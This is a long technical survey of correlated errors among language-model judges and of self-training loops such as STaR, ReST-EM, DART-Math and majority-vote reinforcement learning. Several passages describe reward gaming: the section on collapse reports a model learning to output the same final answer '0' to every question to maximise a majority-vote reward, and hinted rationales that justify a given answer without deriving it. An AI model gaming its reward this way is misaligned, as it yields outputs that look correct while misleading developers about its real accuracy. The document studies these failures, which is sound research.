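A panel of different models should do better if its members tend to make different mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers each solve a problem once, then used their majority answer to choose among twelve answers from one of the four. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, this method was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the majority of the twelve answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was 2.6 points, small enough to be chance.

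The panel fails without warning when every member gives the same wrong answer. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens. Suppose *M* models have average accuracy *a* and error correlation *ρ*, and a model that errs picks one particular tempting answer with probability *s*. The chance that all of them agree on that wrong answer is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

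The blind-spot example has an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.58, and *s* = 1 because the questions are yes/no. With these values, two labellers agree on a wrong answer 21% of the time. Four labellers do so 15% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. The 15% may be too low, because the formula assumes that difficulty varies smoothly between questions. If all four always fail on the same 20% of questions, adding more labellers who also fail on those questions can't bring the figure below 20%.

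In Liu's tests, the four models all gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The majority answer was right on 45.8% of MMLU-Pro, so the models were unanimously right on at most that share, and at least 24% of their unanimous answers were wrong. Liu argues that multiple choice forces wrong answers to coincide, but GPQA is also multiple choice and has fewer options, so the format can't fully explain the higher rate on MMLU-Pro.

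Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured *c* directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. If two labellers are each right 70% of the time, a *c* of 0.60 gives a purity of 90%, compared with 94% if wrong choices are random (*c* = 0.33). Both purities assume that whether one labeller gets a question wrong is independent of whether the other does.

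Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but more accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed.

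Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a measure that subtracts the agreement two independent models of the same accuracy would be expected to show. They studied 130 models, comparing only those from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Some of this similarity may come from the questions, because a good exam writer includes a tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how attractive that answer is to other models. In four example pairs on difficult science questions, the raw rate of shared wrong answers ranged from 2% to 47% of the cases where at least one model was wrong. The cause doesn't affect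 purity, since the filter keeps the wrong label either way, but it does affect whether adding another model is likely to help.

Newer models still share errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges choosing the better of two responses. On the benchmark RewardBench, the judges were right 91–93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. At 92% accuracy, the formulas above imply that about 95% of the verdicts two such judges agree on are correct, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the three judges averaged 71% with a correlation of 0.60, very close to the blind-spot example. Their majority vote scored 68%, lower than the average for individual judges.

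Adding more judges soon stops helping. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula in which *n* judges provide as much statistical information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the average correlation between judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made by pairing each of five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The formula levels off at 1/*ρ*, so no number of judges this correlated would be worth more than about five independent ones.

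An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that tend to be wrong on the same examples. On RewardBench, the ten-judge majority was wrong in 319 cases, and removing one such group corrected 104 of them. But finding the group requires some gold labels.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than the question-answering results, because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction, and because the human figures come from earlier research.

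### Which errors get past each filter

The simplest alternative to agreement is to keep the examples on which the teacher is most confident. A developer can estimate confidence by asking the teacher how sure it is, averaging the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its answer, or training a filter on its internal activations. Selecting by confidence removes mistakes the teacher makes with low confidence but keeps those it makes with high confidence, including many systematic errors.

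Khanbayov and Kurban compared agreement with answer probability by checking how often each measure was higher for a question the model got right than for one it got wrong. For the three models, the rates were 86%, 86% and 91% for agreement, and 77%, 87% and 88% for answer probability. However, answer probability did better on scatter plots and stacked bar charts, which supplied most of the cases where the wrong answers were nearly all the same. Combining the two measures worked better than answer probability alone for every model. The teacher's stated confidence tracked its accuracy less closely than either measure.

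Keeping only the answers two teachers agree on removes mistakes that only one of them makes. It doesn't remove misconceptions they share or, on yes/no questions, errors that match by chance. The best second teacher may therefore be one that is as different as possible from the first. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07.

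But a small model is also wrong more often. With their average accuracies on RewardBench, 89% for leading models and 66% for small ones, I estimate from the formulas above

 that a leading model paired with a small one would produce labels that are about 93% pure and keep 65% of the questions. Two leading models would reach about 94% and keep 89%. Being different is worth little if the second teacher is much weaker. Hossain and colleagues also tried discounting votes from judges with similar errors, but this didn't reliably beat a plain majority.

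The developer can also use the student as the second labeller, keeping a teacher's label only if it matches the student's answer before training. This removes the teacher's errors on examples the student already gets right. The remaining errors are ones the student already makes, and training reinforces them.

This also means that no kept label contradicts the student's first guess. The data can make the student more consistent, but they never directly correct its mistakes, even where the teacher was right. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, students learned from such corrections. Students trained on the weak teacher's unfiltered labels correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on gold labels got wrong. Students also gained less on tasks where their errors initially resembled the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain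 was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

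## Loops that keep only answers matching a key

With an answer key, a model can teach itself without training on its own errors. Because the correction comes from the key, the model can end up far better than it started without a stronger model to copy. But the filter can only keep right answers that the model produces, so in every round it again favours the questions the model already does well.

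### From STaR to ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, from which most of these loops descend. It needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples. One round goes as follows:

1. The developers put the worked examples in the prompt, and the model writes a rationale (its step-by-step reasoning) and an answer for each question.
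2. If the answer matches the key, they keep the rationale and answer.
3. If it doesn't, they ask again with the correct answer shown as a hint, which they call rationalization. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, they keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had worked the problem out unaided.
4. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything they kept.
5. They start again with the new model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

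The model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning to give answers directly, and 72.5% after STaR. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-J scored only 10.7% after STaR, compared with 5.8% after direct fine-tuning.

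Those scores are now dated, but the arithmetic experiment still shows how such a loop can improve a model that starts with very few correct answers. At first, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right. Without hints, it learned in stages, and generally did poorly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. Learning each length made correct answers at the next length common enough to collect.

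Later versions mostly dropped the hints and drew more samples. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a single round, known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on human solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and discarded wrong solutions and those that repeated the same equations. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the remaining solutions and the human ones. This raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own solutions, apparently because they were too alike. On average, 89 of its 100 attempts at a problem were correct, but these included fewer than three distinct solutions.

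*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, which uses several rounds, generating 32 samples per maths problem and keeping at most ten. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google's PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% in the third round. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repetition helped slightly more than extra data. On programming problems, the second round made the model worse, probably because it had overfitted a training set of only 2,342 problems.

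### A reward of 1 or 0

All three methods amount to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for any other. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's chance of solving problem *x*, *z* a sampled solution, and *r* its reward. A policy gradient method changes the model's weights in the direction that increases the expected reward, which for one problem is

$$\nabla p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,r(x,z)\,\nabla \log P(z \mid x)\,\big]$$

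An ordinary fine-tuning step on solution *z* moves the model's weights in the direction ∇log *P*(*z* | *x*), which makes *z* more probable. Filtering out the wrong solutions therefore has the same effect as multiplying this term by a reward of 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones.

The match is exact only for a small step taken straight after sampling, but in practice developers take many steps on one batch of solutions. STaR also uses the model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, and its hinted rationales come from a model that was given the answer. Singh and colleagues derive much the same update from expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in missing data (here, the worked solutions) and refitting the model.

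Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* that each problem influences the model in proportion to its chance of being solved, since ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*. This is the weight *a*(*x*) from the selection formula, which here appears in the training objective.

Their method, TRICE, follows ∇log *p* instead, which removes the weight. It stores one correct solution per problem and reuses it until the model produces another, so a hard problem counts as much as an easy one once the model has solved it. By the end of training on GSM8K, TRICE had correct solutions to 98.8% of the training problems and STaR to 80.2%. Test accuracy was 74.7% for TRICE and 53.5% for STaR. Only part of that gap is due to the weighting, because STaR also trains repeatedly on a fixed set of rationales, which the model came to memorise in these tests.

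### How easy problems take over

Take 1,000 problems the model solves 90% of the time, 1,000 it solves 10% of the time and 1,000 it solves once in a thousand tries. With eight samples per problem, the filter on average leaves this:

| Pass rate | Correct solutions | Share of all solutions | Problems with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,200 | 89.9% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 10.0% | 570 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.1% | 8 |

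Keeping at most one solution per problem changes the shares to 63%, 36% and 0.5%. This cap raises the middle group's share a lot, but it can't add solutions for the 992 hardest problems that have none. Each of those would need about 2,300 samples for a 90% chance of at least one correct solution.

The other way to reach the hard problems is to improve the model. If training on easier problems raised the pass rate on a hard one from 0.001 to 0.05, eight samples would have a 34% chance of including a correct solution. The arithmetic loop worked this way. But practice on easy problems may not carry over to hard ones, and after eight failures a developer can't tell a pass rate of 0.001 from zero.

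Real datasets show the same tilt toward easier problems. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a popular training set for which GPT-3.5 wrote solutions to the MATH training problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most original problems but supplied only 10.5% of the accepted solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had none. Singh and colleagues had correct solutions to only about 5,000 of their 7,500 MATH problems.

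Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, counted how often a STaR loop trained on each question in a science dataset. Over ten rounds, the loop used hard questions once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance also lasts, as 72% of the questions in the least-used quarter across six datasets were still in that quarter three rounds later.

### Where to spend the samples

DART-Math keeps sampling until the hard problems have enough correct solutions. One version collects 40 correct solutions for every problem. Another collects up to 192 per problem, in proportion to how often the model fails it. Tong and colleagues compared both with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 examples for each method. On the MATH test, Mistral-7B scored 38.7% with ordinary sampling, 43.5% with equal numbers of solutions per problem and 45.5% with more solutions for harder problems. Llama3-8B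 improved by similar amounts.

This takes a lot of compute. Tong and colleagues used 160 GPU-days to sample about 150 million solutions. Collecting one correct solution per hard problem would have taken much less, but adding only these to the ordinary dataset made little difference on MATH. The student may still learn little from a problem that has just one correct solution in the dataset.

The average gain over six tests also shrank to about one point for a student already trained on a lot of mathematics and for a much larger student. A separate model specialised in mathematics wrote all the solutions, so the experiment is better evidence about selection than about self-improvement.

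AdaSTaR aims to balance the data within the loop by first sampling the questions that have gone longest without being sampled and, among those, the ones with the lowest pass rate last time. On its own, this produced more right answers with faulty reasoning, so Koh and colleagues made easier questions repeat more often while the model's training accuracy is low. AdaSTaR had the best or joint best accuracy on all six benchmarks and used, on average, 58.6% less compute than the most accurate rival. Its mean accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 75.9% for the same kind of loop with random sampling. Without the extra repetition of easier questions, its mean accuracy fell to 68.3%, though about three-quarters of that drop came from a single test of causal reasoning.

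In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue against concentrating on the hardest problems. They estimated pass rates from 100 samples per problem and trained a small model separately on problems with pass rates above 87.5%, below 12.5% and in between. Training on the middle group worked slightly better than training on all the problems, while training on either of the other groups worked much worse.

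Their method uses three of every eight samples to find the middle group, with help from a model that scores reasoning steps, and devotes the other five to that group. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 45.7% to 47.5% without using more samples. Devoting the extra samples to the hardest group instead lowered the average to 42.2%.

The disagreement with DART-Math probably comes mostly from different sampling budgets. A developer who draws thousands of samples per problem can collect many correct solutions to a problem the model solves 1% of the time, but with an average of eight, most of the extra samples on such a problem are wasted. Xiong and colleagues also train on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so they can't use problems the model always or never solves.

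### Showing the model the answer

Rationalization may yield an example from any question with a known answer, so in principle it closes the coverage gap. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the share of training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%. Half of that increase came from hinted rationales, and the other half came from questions the model could now answer without a hint. The hinted examples therefore seem to have taught the model something it could use on other questions.

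On GSM8K the share rose only from 25.0% to 28.7%, and hinted rationales made up 0.5% of the data. Finding a reason for the answer "grocery cart" is easier than finding a calculation that gives a particular number.

A model that is given the answer as a hint can also repeat it without deriving it. When Phan and colleagues trained a model with hints as part of a different method, it learned to reason almost as it would have without the hint and then insert the correct answer. Singh and colleagues left hints out because hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. Koh and colleagues turned hints off for mathematics because they lowered accuracy.

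Hints are most harmful when the key is wrong. Suppose the key gives 398 for 17 × 24. Without hints, the filter rejects the model's correct answer of 408, and the question usually drops out. The filter keeps the wrong label only if the model also answers 398. With hints, the developer shows the model 398 after rejecting 408, and the model writes a justification for the wrong answer.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 keys are wrong, the model solves 70% of the questions, and it matches a wrong key 5% of the time. Without hints, the kept set has 686 correct labels and one wrong one. If hints then lead the model to match the key on 90% of the failures, they add about 265 correct labels and 17 wrong ones. The share of correct labels falls from 99.9% to 98.1%, close to the key's 98% accuracy.

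The share of hinted examples with wrong labels rises as the model improves. If the model solved 98% of the questions, about half of the hinted examples would have wrong labels, because the model would make few real mistakes. In Ansari and colleagues' physics audit, hardly any of a strong model's apparent failures were its own errors. Training that model on its justifications of the official answers to those questions would mostly have trained it on errors in the answer key.

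Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. One CommonsenseQA question is about where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the answer in the key is the train station. A model that chose the airport would have to explain why the train station is right.

### Learning from rejected answers

When the model never solves a problem, all its answers are wrong, and the loops described so far discard them, though V-STaR uses them to train a separate verifier. Training the model to avoid these answers gives it some signal about the problems it fails to solve. It also discourages the model from repeating its earlier mistakes. Correctness-filtered data can't do this for mistakes the model makes every time.

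Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that training 7-billion-parameter models on their own correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems helped as much as doubling the number of problems with solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini. But adding more correct solutions to the same problems could stop helping or even do harm, because some contained irrelevant or incorrect steps that the model learned to repeat.

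Setlur and colleagues then added wrong solutions, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. Pairing whole right and wrong solutions hardly helped as the number of problems grew. Finding the first step after which the model usually fails, and training against the solution up to that point, reduced error about as much as using eight times as much data. Error falls slowly with more data of this kind, so on their fitted curves this corresponds to cutting the error rate by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

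In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems and trained models either to make the right answers more likely or to make the wrong ones less likely. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make wrong answers less likely improved its first-attempt accuracy about as much as standard reinforcement learning did.

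Their explanation is that lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of the alternatives, mostly those the model was already likely to give. Suppose a model answers *x* < −3 to the earlier inequality 70% of the time, *x* > −3 (the right answer) 20% of the time, and something else 10% of the time. If training halves the probability of *x* < −3 and the other answers keep their proportions, the right answer rises to 43%. If the model almost never answers *x* > −3, the probability goes to other mistakes instead. Rejecting a wrong answer therefore doesn't identify the right one, except on yes/no questions, where only one alternative remains.

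Some methods lose even this signal. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, scores each answer relative to the average for the same problem. If all eight sampled answers are wrong, for example, the model learns nothing from them.

The choice of wrong answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and cites a 2025 result by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, DPO on right and wrong answers beat fine-tuning on right answers alone by 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.3 for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

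### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning do better on the first attempt, but that the original models catch up as *k* grows and sometimes overtake them. In those cases, the trained models would have lost some solutions they used to find occasionally.

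Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training only on right answers raised first-attempt accuracy, but with more than eight attempts the model did worse than before training. Two standard reinforcement learning methods also generally lost their advantage by 256 attempts.

The tilt towards easy problems could raise first-attempt accuracy while reducing the share of problems the model can solve given many attempts. For example, if a model solves every problem 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, first-attempt accuracy rises from 10% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the old model solves practically all of them and the new one only half.

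Some training runs avoid this loss. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@*k* at every *k* they tested, though the gain was usually largest for a single attempt. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model only on wrong answers, it matched or beat the untrained model even at 256 attempts. They describe the method as refining what the model already knows, not as adding new ability, and say it keeps answers varied because it doesn't concentrate probability on a few solutions.

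Another of their experiments supports the view that training can bring out existing ability. Qwen3-4B scores 94.5% on MATH in its long-reasoning mode. Training its mode without long reasoning on wrong answers alone brought that mode to 94.0%, while training it on right answers alone didn't help.

Pass@*k* can credit an untrained model with solving problems it almost always gets wrong. A model with a pass rate of 0.001 on a problem has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, and when answers are short, some of those successes may be lucky guesses. If training raises the pass rate to 0.9, the gain may count as sharpening under this test, even though someone who asks the question once will now usually get a right answer, which almost never happened before.

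GPT-J's improvement at arithmetic is harder to describe as sharpening. It went from getting almost no long sums right to getting most of them right. After Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to its training, it also solved many with nine or ten digits, longer than any it had trained on. Worked examples had shown it how to do column addition, but it learned to carry out the method far beyond what it could do at the start. It did so by building on shorter sums that it could already sometimes solve. A model with a blind spot can't improve this way if the problem has no easier version, and more rounds of the same loop are unlikely to help.

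## Loops that train on the model's own majority answer

STaR and its successors need an answer key. On questions without known answers, a developer can instead train the model towards its own most common answer. Such a loop often improves the model a great deal before it does any harm, even though nothing outside the model corrects its usual errors, and researchers disagree about why.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this loop in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had a 540-billion-parameter model write several reasoned solutions to each unlabelled question, then fine-tuned it on the solutions that led to its most common answer. Its score on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

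*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote to set the reward for reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and a program finds the most common final answer. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the solutions, and the updated model writes new ones, so the labels change along with the model. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without their answers.

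Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. Llama-3.1-8B gained less on MATH-500, rising from 48.6% to 63.7%. Gains were also smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level of MATH-500 separately, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

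On AMC problems, the smaller model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority answers, which would have been its limit if training had only taught it to give those answers every time. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as when it trained on the gold labels.

### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

At the start of the AIME run, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched what a gold label would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose that of sixteen solutions, four give the wrong answer 210, two give the right answer 204, and the rest each give a different wrong answer. The majority label is 210, which is wrong, but the ten scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so only six of the sixteen rewards are wrong.

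Those six matter more than their number suggests, because the only answer that gets a reward is wrong. GRPO also gives each matching solution a larger push when the majority is weak. It subtracts the question's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. As *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out, if a share *f* of the solutions match the label, each of them gets a push of √((1 − *f*)/*f*). That is 0.5 for a majority of 80% and 2 for one of 20%. The 20% majority has a quarter as many solutions as the 80% majority, but each gets four times the push, so the total push on the model is the same.

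### How voting sharpens one question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated voting does to a single question. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, and *β* is the strength of that penalty. The best trade-off multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power of its reward divided by *β*, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The majority answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has 0, so

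$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With *β* = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is right. If it is wrong and the right answer starts at 30%, the right answer falls to 18%, 8% and 3% over the same rounds.

Real training is slower, because a single update moves the model only part of the way to the best trade-off. He and colleagues prove that *p* still approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier, similar proof. Both proofs treat each question separately and assume that training on other questions doesn't affect it.

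He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH problems, with a separate run of 100 passes for each problem. The reward was the model's confidence in its own solution rather than a majority vote, but their theory predicts the same sharpening. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it initially favored, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the favored answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

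### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared majority-vote and gold rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained on MATH or on old AIME problems, both rewards reached about the same peak accuracy, roughly doubling the model's accuracy on problems from other competitions. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the majority-vote run matched the gold run for 400 to 600 steps, and then its accuracy fell sharply while the gold run kept improving.

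The majority-vote reward jumped at the moment accuracy fell. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because if every sample ends with the answer 0, the majority answer is 0 and every sample matches it.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula.

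Sharpening alone doesn't predict this, because the proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, and 0 is unlikely to have been the model's majority answer to either question at the start. The tendency to answer 0 must have spread from one question to another.

He et al. saw the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They tried five rewards based on votes or confidence and tuned four training settings, but nearly every run eventually declined, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. When they trained for 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 different problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across all three random seeds.

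Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason. Once all the samples for a question agree, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from that question. On a small set, this soon happens for every question, and training more or less stops by itself. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every question.

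In another experiment, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which nearly all the model's majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, almost all of the model's answers to each problem agreed, and every label was wrong. Yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had gone up. Looking at each question separately can't explain how wrong labels on some questions improved the answers to others.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

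Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue for looking at the whole batch. A training step adds up the changes from many questions and applies the sum to the model's shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

A wrong label therefore has little effect on how the model answers that question. In the first batch of their main run, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one right sample. They estimate that the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these questions, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

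What matters, then, is whether the wrong labels push the model in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E, \qquad m = \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert}$$

Here *s* is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is lost, and *m* is the misdirection. Shrinkage works like a lower learning rate, so the model learns the same thing more slowly, while misdirection changes what it learns.

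If the pushes from 100 wrong labels are unrelated, they partly cancel and add up to only about 10 times a single push. If they all point the same way, they add up to 100 times a single push. For a batch of *B* questions with a share *ε* of wrong labels, this gives

$$m^2 = \varepsilon k^2\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

where *k* is the typical size of an error's push relative to a gold push, *ρ*<sub>*e*</sub> is the average alignment between the errors on two questions, and *ρ*<sub>*g*</sub> is the same for the gold updates. In this formula *ρ*<sub>*e*</sub> plays the part of error coherence.

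For their main model, Wilson and colleagues measured a *ρ*<sub>*g*</sub> of about 0.022 on questions with a right majority. If half the labels are wrong, *k* is 1 and the errors are unrelated, misdirection is 0.61 with 16 questions in the batch, 0.28 with 256 and 0.07 with 4,096. When the errors are instead as well aligned as the gold updates, misdirection at those batch sizes is 0.66, 0.54 and 0.50, and no batch size brings it below 0.50.

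To compare real rewards, Wilson and colleagues took one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, changed only the rewards, and measured the cosine of the angle between each resulting update and the gold update. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the update points away from gold.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Cosine with gold update |
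|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Gold, with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold, with flips by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, with more flips by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The figures include a correction for sampling noise, which can push an estimate slightly above 1. The length rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct, so every flip favoured short responses. Flipping 20% of labels at random shrinks the expected update by 40% without changing its direction, while flipping the same number by a shared rule ruins the direction.

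Majority voting had a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, on all five models tested. A trained reward model had a measurably lower cosine of 0.98, probably because it gives higher scores to certain kinds of response on every question.

The main comparison leaves out questions where all sixteen samples are wrong, which matter most for blind spots. The model learns nothing from gold rewards on these questions, but majority voting often still rewards one of the wrong answers. When Wilson and colleagues put such questions back in for their main model, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still within error of 1. But misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, which by my calculation puts the update about 28° from the gold-reward update, up from 22°.

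They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with each reward. The majority answer was right on only 34% of the questions in the first batch. On 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, all held out from training, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. It went from right to wrong on three of the other 68.

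Training on gold labels still worked better than training on majority votes. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, close to the 26 points from gold. But it raised the accuracy of the majority over 64 samples only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for gold. So majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more often, as the sharpening account predicts, and did much less to change which answer that was. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap with gold labels.

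### How far the two accounts fit together

The sharpening formula applies when a question's own label has the most influence on the model's answer to it, which is roughly the case when a developer trains on one problem, or on a few problems hundreds of times. Wilson and colleagues measured single updates on large batches of mostly fresh questions, where the other questions have more influence. The run by He and colleagues on 32 questions with wrong majority answers shows both effects. The model trained on the same wrong labels at every step until it settled on them, while whatever the updates had in common improved its answers to other questions.

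Wilson and colleagues' run also stops early. It covers about 5,100 questions (20 steps of 256), while Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600. The setups differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but Wilson and colleagues' run might well have declined if it had continued.

Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps already had an average cosine of 0.03 with each other, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates and 0.001 for a random reward. Even this slight alignment could become a problem, because errors in a consistent direction grow in proportion to the number of steps, while errors in random directions grow only with its square root.

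I suspect collapse happens when the errors become coherent. A tendency to answer 0 pushes the model the same way on every question, so a bigger batch can't average it out. This would make the two accounts compatible, but Wilson and colleagues didn't follow a run into collapse, so the idea is untested. It also doesn't explain how the tendency starts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published a month after their paper, still describes the field as lacking a formal framework for when self-generated labels are reliable.

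### Consensus training on charts

An experiment by Khanbayov and Kurban on chart questions offers a way to test these accounts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 250 charts, labelling each with the model's majority answer across eight drawings of the same data. They repeated this five times, and tested the model on pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which they had left out of training.

The accuracy of the majority answer fell in all five runs, by 4 to 21 points on the kinds of chart in the training data and by 10 to 27 points on the two new kinds. On the new kinds, the model's answers also agreed with each other more than before. Accuracy on a single drawing fell in every run for the new kinds. For the kinds in the training data, it fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in the other two.

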